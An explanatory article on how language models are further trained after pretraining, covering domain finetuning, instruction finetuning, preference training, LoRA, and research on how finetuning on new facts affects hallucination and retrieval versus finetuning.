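# Domain Finetuning, Instruction Finetuning and Alignment as Stages of Language-Model Training

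## Base models and the three kinds of further training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of general text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but is an unreliable assistant, so developers usually finetune it, or train it further, in one or more of three ways. Domain-specific finetuning uses material from one field, such as medicine or law. Instruction finetuning uses many kinds of request, each paired with a good answer. Preference training, commonly called "alignment", uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Like pretraining, all three change the weights so that some text becomes more probable and other text less.

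### What a base model does with a question

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Pretraining now often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on the later stages of training.

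The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "So long and thanks for", it might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

A base model continues a question as it would any other text, and on the web another question often comes next. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capital of Germany. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two similar, real failures from early GPT models. One model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Another, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote that the small dog crossed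 the road.

Base models can answer questions, but they don't do so by default. If the user writes "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, an answer becomes the likely continuation, because the training text includes many lists of frequently asked questions. Lambert adds that base models are becoming more flexible, partly through midtraining, a late part of pretraining on selected data.

### The loss, and which tokens count

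Training needs a number for how bad the predictions are. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the total is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. During training these earlier tokens are always the correct ones, whatever the model itself would have produced.

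Suppose the right answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the three losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and they add up to 2.303. That is also $-\log 0.1$, and 0.1 is the product of the three probabilities, i.e. the probability of the whole answer. Lowering the summed loss therefore means making the whole answer more probable. The middle token contributes more than half the loss, so it has the most to give: raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.5 would bring the total down to 1.609, while making the last token certain would save only 0.223. After each batch of text an algorithm called gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. (Some formulas, including the one Jurafsky and Martin give for pretraining, divide by the number of tokens. The example would then come to 0.768.)

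Pretraining counts every token towards the loss. Instruction finetuning uses the same formula, but developers usually mask the prompt, which means the loss skips it. If a forty-token prompt comes before the three-token answer above, the loss is still 2.303, however poorly the model predicts the prompt tokens. The probability of every answer token still depends on the prompt, but the model isn't trained to write users' questions. In a conversation with several replies, developers count either the last reply or all the assistant's replies. The loss normally includes the token that ends a reply, so that the model learns to stop.

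A chat template, a short piece of code that ships with the model, first converts the conversation into a single string of tokens. Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model. The template wraps every message in special tokens that mark its role, beginning and end. After the last user message, it adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues the string from there.

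Templates differ between model families. Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* that a small mismatch between template and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can break training. OpenAI's newer Harmony format also puts a model's reasoning, its calls to outside tools and its final answer in separate channels.

RLHF Book has a small exercise that shows the effects of the template and masking. The student finetunes OLMo 2, a base model with about a billion weights, on a set of human-written instructions and prints its replies every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred more steps, it gives short answers and stops.

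### Which weights change, and how far

Full finetuning, the most direct approach, updates every weight in the model. Its drawback is that each finetuned version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes, and that training it takes 1.2 terabytes of graphics-card memory.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Much of a network consists of weight matrices that multiply an input $x$. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, as it is, and computes

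$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is tiny. In GPT-3 a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million entries; with $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, and the model then runs at its old speed. With this rank, and with additions to only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, LoRA averaged 87.2 with the small model RoBERTa-base against 86.4 for full finetuning, though the second figure came from earlier publications and not from a fresh run. The recipe has lasted: *BaLoRA* (2026), which develops a Bayesian version, describes the same two matrices, the same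 zero start and the same merge.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from an earlier stage, and developers often save several and keep the one that does best on a test set. They can also keep a checkpoint frozen for comparison. In preference training, this frozen checkpoint is called the reference model, and it is normally a copy of the model from the start of that training.

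KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its reference. If $p$ is the model in training, $q$ is the reference, and the sum runs over every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the current model, of the log of the ratio between the probability that model gives an answer and the probability the reference gives it. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the reference gives each 0.5, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.193. Swapping the two models gives 0.223, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one. Many preference methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score they try to raise. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*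 that a larger multiple keeps the model closer to where it started.

### Stages and methods

Here, domain-specific finetuning means further training on material from one field. When the material is raw text, such as journal articles, this is continued pretraining, which applies the same next-token loss to every token of the new documents. The material can also be worked tasks, such as clinical notes paired with the right billing codes. Instruction finetuning trains a model on many kinds of requests and answers, and aims to make it respond to requests in general, including kinds missing from the training data. Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better, so its data also includes information about what not to write, which a collection of good answers lacks.

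Domain finetuning, instruction finetuning and alignment are stages, or steps in a pipeline that each have a purpose. A method is the loss or algorithm used to carry out a stage. The literature often conflates the two. Jurafsky and Martin and RLHF Book both give "supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) as another name for instruction tuning, but SFT only means training a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, which can serve any of the stages. SFT on clinical notes and billing codes is domain finetuning, while SFT on thousands of assorted requests is instruction finetuning. SFT can also be used for preference training. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the simplest preference method, the developer generates many answers to each prompt, keeps those that a scoring model rates highest, and runs ordinary SFT on them.

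LoRA determines which parameters training may change but leaves the purpose and the loss open, so it belongs to neither list. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes using it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in every phase of training. A diagram that shows "continued pretraining", "LoRA" and "instruction tuning" as separate kinds of finetuning, like one that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) drew for an earlier draft of their textbook, therefore mixes a method of updating parameters with types of training. A developer could do continued pretraining or instruction finetuning with or without LoRA.

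"Alignment" also has several meanings. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft uses it for instruction tuning and preference training together, but by January 2026 they were using it for the preference stage alone. More broadly, it means using any kind of training to make a model behave as its developers or users intend. "Preference training" is therefore a less ambiguous name for the preference stage.

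### One request, four models

An invented case shows what each stage tends to add. The replies below are illustrations, not real model output. The request is: "Summarise this discharge note for the patient. 74F adm w/ CAP, IV ceftriaxone then PO amoxicillin. AKI, resolved. Hold lisinopril until BMP recheck 1 wk." In plain English, a 74-year-old woman was admitted with pneumonia and given antibiotics. She also had a sudden kidney injury, which resolved, and she should pause her blood-pressure drug until a blood test in a week.

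A base model would tend to continue the document: "Follow up in clinic. Summarise this discharge note for the nurse. 58M adm w/ chest pain." The model follows the pattern of an exercise sheet and generates the next exercise.

A base model with further training on hospital records would probably also continue the text instead of summarizing it, but the continuation would be more convincing: "Cr 1.9 on admission, 1.0 at discharge. Complete 5-day course of amoxicillin. Return precautions reviewed." The abbreviations are right and the kidney values are plausible, but the values are made up.

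An instruct model without preference training would do the task: "The patient is a 74-year-old woman admitted with community-acquired pneumonia and treated with antibiotics. An acute kidney injury resolved. Lisinopril is on hold until a metabolic panel in one week." This is accurate, but it describes the patient in language meant for her doctor.

After preference training, the reply might be: "You were in hospital with a lung infection, and you had antibiotics for it. Your kidneys were under strain for a while but have recovered. Please don't take lisinopril, your blood pressure tablet, until you've had a blood test next week." Judges would probably prefer this version. They might also prefer one that ends with reassurance the note doesn't support, and training on their judgements would then teach the model to add such reassurance.

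The differences between real models are less clear-cut. A base model will often produce a reasonable summary if the request ends with the word "Summary:", and most models labelled "instruct" have already had preference training.

### Where the three-part picture comes from

The three kinds of further training appeared one at a time, as answers to different problems, and none of the four projects described here used all three. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, wanted good classifiers from few labelled examples. Their system, ULMFiT, pretrained a small network on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on text from the target task, and only then learned to classify. It cut errors by 18 to 24 per cent on most of their six datasets. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, scaled up the middle step. They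 gave RoBERTa, which predicts masked words rather than next tokens, a second phase of pretraining on billions of tokens from a single field, and found gains on classification tasks in all four fields they tried. Both projects still trained a separate classifier for each task. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, instead rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions and finetuned one model of 137 billion weights on all of them. The model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no examples in the prompt and on kinds of task absent from its finetuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI then finetuned GPT-3 with human preferences.

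## Domain-specific finetuning: teaching facts, vocabulary and formats

A developer who wants a model for medicine or law can continue pretraining on the field's raw text, use SFT on its tasks, or do both. Nobody has to write answers for continued pretraining, but it often takes billions of tokens of text. A few thousand prompts with answers may be enough for SFT, though each pair is expensive in expert fields. Developers mostly expect continued pretraining to add vocabulary, phrasing and facts. They expect SFT to teach the model how to use them, e.g. to arrange a clinical note in the order a hospital uses.

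In 2019, researchers built BioBERT by continuing to pretrain a general model on biomedical text. Gururangan and colleagues then compared the effect of this practice across fields and called it domain-adaptive pretraining. Their RoBERTa models only had to supply useful features to a classifier. When a model has to answer in prose, continued pretraining can make it more familiar with a field's documents but worse at answering questions about them.

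Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, tried both kinds of training on Taiwanese law, with mixed results. They started with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model that other developers had already adapted to Traditional Chinese. They continued its pretraining on 56 billion tokens of Taiwanese legal text, 41 billion of German legal text (German law has influenced Taiwan's) and 10 billion of other material, then used SFT on general conversations and legal tasks. Accuracy on four-option questions from the bar and judicial exams rose from 24.9 to 28.6 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On questions from a law journal, it stayed at 33.5 per cent. Both kinds of training took place between the two measurements, so the small gain on the exam questions can't be credited to continued pretraining alone.

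Chen and colleagues also used LoRA to give two other models only the legal SFT. Mistral Nemo's exam accuracy rose from 27.2 to 37.8 per cent, but Llama 3 Instruct's fell from 38.8 to 36.6. Both models got worse at legal essays. When GPT-4o marked the essays, Mistral Nemo dropped from 74.3 to 62.0 points and Llama 3 Instruct from 68.3 to 51.4. There were only 40 essay questions, but these are large drops.

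### Continued pretraining in German medicine

Before-and-after scores like these don't show what a model learns first. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked learning across 18 checkpoints per model. They took eight instruct models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and trained each one on a single pass through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. Before testing a checkpoint, they blended its weights with those of the original instruct model (called merging) to preserve its ability to follow requests.

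Multiple-choice questions in German, mostly from medical exams and courses, measured factual knowledge. To measure the quality of free answers, Doll and colleagues had each checkpoint respond to 216 medical prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged whether its answer or the unadapted model's was better. They then fitted a curve to each series of scores:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\,(1 - e^{-x/\tau}).$$

Here $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and $\tau$ determines how quickly the score approaches $A$. The model has made 90 per cent of its eventual gain when $e^{-x/\tau} = 0.1$, or at $x = \tau \ln 10 \approx 2.3\tau$.

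Judged quality made nine tenths of its gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. Factual knowledge therefore improved more slowly, but over the same period of training. A model that matched both medians would have made about two thirds of its factual gain by 1.7 billion tokens.

The statistical support for the lag is weak. For two of the eight models, the accuracy scores were too flat or noisy to fit. Five of the other six settled earlier on judged quality than on accuracy (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The median difference within a model was 1.5 billion tokens (95 per cent confidence interval −0.3 to 3.9 billion). Doll and colleagues call the lag a consistent tendency and decline to quantify the speed-up precisely.

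Other measurements support this. When the judge scored separate aspects of each answer, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising until the end of training. Doll and colleagues also compared how often each token occurs in a model's answers before and after adaptation, which requires no judge. In the five models with a usable fit, this shift in wording reached 90 per cent of its final size after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. The models apparently learned the style of German medical writing before they learned much of its content. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria, only two of the eight models finished above their starting score, and these two had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy. A developer who relied on the judge alone might have stopped training too early.

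Doll and colleagues also tested whether an adapted small model can replace a larger general one. After adaptation, the judge's score for Qwen2.5 7B against the unadapted 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would be parity. Smaller models remained much further behind. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7B model. In multiple-choice accuracy, the adapted 4B and 8B models of the Qwen3 family reached at least 92.5 per cent of the next larger model's score. These comparisons are useful to a hospital choosing between two models it could run today, but they don't separate the effect of adaptation from that of size, because the larger models had no extra training on German medical text.

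Qwen3 8B scored slightly lower after finetuning than before in the judged comparison. The improvement per unit of computation also fell steeply with model size, from 63 percentage points per $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 5 in the largest. No doctor graded any of the answers.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), compared an adapted 7B Qwen2.5 model with a general 24B Mistral model. Adaptation multiplied the smaller model's win rate by about 3.5. As side effects, the merged models sometimes mixed languages and became wordier.

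### Why SFT teaches a format more easily than a fact

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on 8,000 factual questions, each with a short answer. All 8,000 examples train the model to answer briefly and then stop, but only one trains it on any particular fact. The base model can usually produce the format already if the prompt contains a few examples, so SFT only has to make it the default. If a fact was missing from pretraining, SFT has to teach it from scratch.

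This also makes SFT results easy to misread. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model may score better after SFT because it has adapted to the answer format or learned a shortcut, without gaining any knowledge. An experiment has to separate facts the model already had from facts that are new to it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this kind. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement; here it means a wrong answer to a test question that the model should have been able to answer from pretraining. They used a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they put each one to it in ten different prompts, each with four worked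 examples, and collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36 per cent of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the finetuned models on other questions.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the training examples and its accuracy had fallen, with larger drops when the training data contained more unknown facts. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on facts the model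 had originally known securely fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

A simple linear formula describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6 per cent when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, accuracy drops to 36.4 per cent, slightly below where it began. The damage therefore depends on how many new facts the model has learned, and those it hasn't learned do little harm.

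Training worked best on facts that the model got right in some prompts but not others. The model then scored 43.6 per cent on the full test, against 40.5 per cent after training on facts it always got right. Training on facts the model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall other such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues' remedies are to stop training early or to remove the unknown examples. Both work for teaching a format, but they are not much use to a developer who wants to teach the new facts.

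### How new facts damage old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the damage in small models with 44 million weights. To control everything the models knew, they trained them from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common. Their scores then plateaued before they began to connect particular people with particular facts. As soon as that happened, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never encountered.

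Zucchet and colleagues then finetuned the models on new people. Performance on the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Replaying some of the old biographies during finetuning only partly helped. Finetuning on a subset of the old people didn't cause a collapse, so the cause was the new facts rather than further training itself.

The timing differs from Gekhman and colleagues' result, in which the harm came late. The size of the networks may be one reason, since a small model trained only on biographies has little else to keep its weights from shifting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the late pattern again in larger pretrained models, repeating the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In the first one or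 two passes, the models picked up the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93 per cent. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts, but it didn't fall when the training data contained no new facts.

Stopping after a few passes isn't always enough. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model for three passes on questions about invented people. They kept three kinds of fact familiar to the model and made every example of a fourth kind, such as each person's university subject, new. Accuracy on known facts of that fourth kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on questions drawn from Wikidata fell too. Leaving some familiar examples of the same kind in the data greatly reduced the harm. This is a problem for developers because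 a specialised dataset can easily contain a kind of fact that is wholly new to the model, such as a company's internal product codes.

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the facts. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, because their models' attention patterns stayed stable during finetuning and a toy network without attention reproduced the collapse. Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Training on a few familiar facts at the end restored that attention and reduced the errors.

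Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment helps here. They allowed training to change only some of the weights, and measured the percentage of correct answers on each kind of fact:

| Weights that training could change | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
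| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format, but it learned almost no new facts and forgot few old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training everything. This favours Zucchet and colleagues' account, though it needn't contradict what Dang and colleagues saw. Attention's inputs come partly from the feed-forward layers, so attention can shift even when its own weights are frozen. The weaker attention to names may therefore result from the overwriting.

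A further experiment suggests that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about invented places. When the places had plausible names such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities, and made more as the number of new facts grew. With random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts, so the mistakes weren't caused by a lack of capacity. This is a problem for domain finetuning, since new drugs have names that resemble those of old drugs.

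Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy. Then they add the new facts, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's. This cut the forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones.

Another source of false answers, besides interference, is that SFT rewards the model for answering. If the target answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, training teaches it to produce plausible detail without knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that incentive by editing the training answers. They split 3,468 answers from an instruction dataset into claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall each claim when asked differently worded questions. They then had another model rewrite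 the answers without the claims the base model couldn't recall. About 79 per cent of the factual claims remained.

In short biographies of 500 people, the share of the model's claims supported by the person's Wikipedia article rose from 36.0 per cent with ordinary SFT to 56.2 per cent with the edited answers. But the model now declined to write biographies of 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the use. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had been making things up, although on a second test the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects. The model became more careful about showing the limits of its knowledge, but it did not gain any.

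### Putting the facts in before SFT

If SFT is a poor way to teach facts, a developer can try to teach them earlier. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that finetuned models often fail on their own training examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and counted it as unlearned if the model chose the right answer in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. Across ten datasets, 15.3 per cent of examples were unlearned after training had converged. A model trained to write an answer may fail to pick it from a list, so this test may overstate how much was left unlearned.

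They identified five causes: the base model lacks the background knowledge; it assigns high confidence to a claim that contradicts the example; the dataset contradicts itself; later examples overwrite earlier ones; or the training is too short for rare and complicated cases. To supply missing background knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar item, continued pretraining on a mixture of 20% these documents and 80% general text, and then repeated the original SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points, whereas more passes of SFT had brought only marginal gains. The result supports the usual practice of using continued pretraining to teach facts and SFT to teach the task. However, the documents were chosen to fill gaps the researchers had already found, an advantage that a developer with a general collection of medical text would not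 have.

Continued pretraining can teach a model facts from a small collection of raw text, but the facts have to be repeated many times in different words. The web does this for well-known facts, whereas a company manual may state a fact only once. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a small set of documents in many forms, including explanations, case studies, dialogues and questions with answers, and continued pretraining on the results. They tested this with 200 Wikipedia passages and a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion weights, which had to answer questions without seeing the passages. Accuracy was 58.2 per cent with five rewritten versions of each passage and 70.74 per cent with 27. Their largest runs used up to 3,200 versions of each passage, about 4,000 times the original amount of text.

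A developer who controls pretraining can mix the domain data in from the start, which is called specialized pretraining, and then finetune on the same data as usual. Tests have used models with a billion weights, 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and collections of about 300 million tokens each from chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. If 2 per cent of the pretraining tokens come from one of these collections, the model trains on it about 13 times before finetuning begins.

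So much repetition reduces overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text from the field, as long as the collection is large enough. The general text that surrounds the domain data in pretraining discourages memorisation, and the model needs less adjustment during finetuning. After finetuning, the mixed model's loss on unseen domain text was lower than an ordinary model's by 0.8 per cent in chemistry, 1.5 per cent in proofs and 2.0 per cent in music. These differences are small, but the mixed model needed only 57 to 71 per cent as many pretraining tokens to reach the ordinary model's final loss. On proofs it beat an ordinary model three times its size. It also lost less general knowledge during finetuning.

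The benefit was largest for fields whose text is unlike ordinary web text, and it shrank or reversed when a collection of a few million tokens was repeated too often. Cost is the bigger obstacle. Most developers who adapt a model start from one that somebody else has pretrained, so they can't use this option.

### Supplying facts at the time of the question

A developer can also keep facts in documents instead of in the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that facts stored in weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. With retrieval, the developer updates a fact by replacing a document, and the user can check the passage an answer is based on.

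Retrieval is therefore the better choice for facts that change, are private, or have to be exactly right. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose under the ward's current protocol, the answer is in one document, and last year's answer may be dangerous. Finetuning on the protocol would risk all the damage described above and would have to be repeated with each revision. Doll and colleagues also expect that, where factual precision matters most, continued pretraining will be less effective alone than when combined with retrieval from curated medical sources.

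*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents that were not in the training data, but notes that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it.

Retrieval also helps less when a question calls for more than looking something up. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared a general and a medically finetuned model, each with 4 billion weights, with and without passages from a textbook-style collection. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, finetuning beat retrieval by a significant margin, and retrieval didn't significantly help either model. These questions typically describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step, and a textbook passage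 that shares their vocabulary may not contain the inference needed to answer them. The comparison covers only one model size, one exam and one collection, and the earlier studies that Doll and colleagues cite did find that retrieval improved medical answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that retrieval can replace competence in the field.

The two approaches also work well together. A developer can use SFT to teach a model the layout of a discharge letter and retrieval to supply the drug doses.

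### Specialist against general models

Specialist models are often compared with general models that are newer, larger or both, so the most informative comparisons hold the starting model fixed. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medically finetuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its general counterpart. The specialist did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more often overconfident. An analysis of the network's components found that finetuning had made the model rely too heavily on certain components that respond to jargon, and found no evidence that it had reorganised the model's knowledge.

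Tests on wound images gave a similar result. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested several models on previously unseen photographs of wounds. Neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical adaptation of its Gemma 3 model, beat ordinary Gemma 3. ChatGPT scored 72.5 per cent and Claude 62.1, both ahead of the medical models. This last comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size, because the commercial systems are far larger, but it is the relevant one for a clinic choosing a model.

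*MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on long medical dialogues spread over several hospital admissions. The specialist medical models didn't consistently beat the strongest general models. MedGemma 27B had the best overall score among the specialists, largely because it was good at declining unanswerable questions, but it was weak on questions that required evidence from more than one admission. Training on medical text doesn't obviously teach a model to keep track of a patient's history across a long conversation, which was most of the task here.

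*MEDSYN* (2026), a test of diagnosis from several kinds of clinical evidence, found an exception in cardiology and respiratory medicine, where medical models averaged 64.1 per cent, proprietary general models 60.0, and open general models with ten times as many weights 46.2. The paper suggests that these specialties depend on learned correspondences, such as that between the shape of a heart trace and a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, which finetuning may capture better than size does. But it examined eight specialties, so a four-point lead in one could partly be luck. The proprietary models performed most consistently across the eight.

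How much domain finetuning helps probably depends largely on how well pretraining has already covered the field. English medical text is plentiful on the web, so a general model of 2026 has seen a lot of it, and a narrow finetuning set may add little beyond its own quirks. German clinical text is scarcer, and most of the Qwen models benefited from training on more of it. A hospital's own abbreviations don't appear on the web. Before training, a developer can test coverage with little effort by asking the general model a few hundred questions from the field and checking which ones it gets wrong, and whether it gets them right once the relevant document is in the prompt.

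## Instruction finetuning: teaching a model to answer requests

Suppose a law firm finetunes a base model to label contract clauses, using 10,000 clauses with labels such as "termination" or "indemnity". All the prompts have the same form, and the answers come from a short list. Another developer finetunes the same model on 10,000 requests that have little in common, such as planning a weekend in Lisbon, fixing a line of code, shortening an email, or explaining a tax rule. Both developers use SFT, but only the second is doing instruction finetuning, because instruction finetuning requires broad data.

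Breadth matters because it changes what a model has to learn to lower its loss. The clause model can do so by learning what termination clauses look like, but no such rule works for the mixed requests, because good answers to them share little except that they do what the prompt asks. To check that a model has learned to follow instructions in general, a developer has to test it on kinds of request that were missing from training.

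### FLAN and unseen kinds of task

Wei and colleagues designed such a test for FLAN, their instruction-tuned model that beat the larger GPT-3. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. For film reviews, one template might have the model judge whether a review is positive, while another might reverse the task and have it write a positive review. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they left every dataset of that type out of training. Leaving out only one would prove little, because the model could still learn the task from the others. Super-NaturalInstructions, a later collection, has 25 datasets for natural language inference.

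FLAN's performance on unseen task clusters rose as more clusters were added to its training data, and it was still rising at seven, the most tested. On ten datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The gains disappeared on tasks that already amounted to continuing text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun reference, most of which ask the model to complete a sentence.

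Versions of FLAN with 68 and 137 billion weights improved on unseen tasks, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse, perhaps because learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity. This result is now mainly of historical interest. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with only 2 billion weights scored above 80 per cent on a standard test of instruction following. Better base models are probably part of the reason, but the training data also changed. FLAN learned from academic tasks, many with one-word answers, whereas after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 developers began to collect the kinds of request that users make. Instruction finetuning is also seldom the last stage now. Lambert describes it as teaching format and preparing the model for preference training and reinforcement learning.

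### Where the requests and answers come from

People write some of the data. Jurafsky and Martin report that 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 requests with answers in 65 languages for the Aya collection. Because this is slow and expensive, developers have more often converted existing datasets, as Wei and colleagues did, or had language models write the examples.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried to improve GPT-3 with data that GPT-3 had written. They started from 175 tasks of their own. In each round, they showed the model eight instructions, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and had it write more. The model then wrote an input and an output for every new instruction. For classification tasks, it had to choose the label first, because otherwise the inputs tended to fit only one label. When asked to write inputs for a grammar error detection task, for example,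 GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. A filter removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, which left 52,445.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found only 54 per cent valid in every part. Finetuning GPT-3 on the examples still raised its score for overlap with the reference answers on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model finetuned on human demonstrations. The gain can't have come from new facts, since GPT-3 itself wrote all the answers. Before finetuning, it had mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at an appropriate point.

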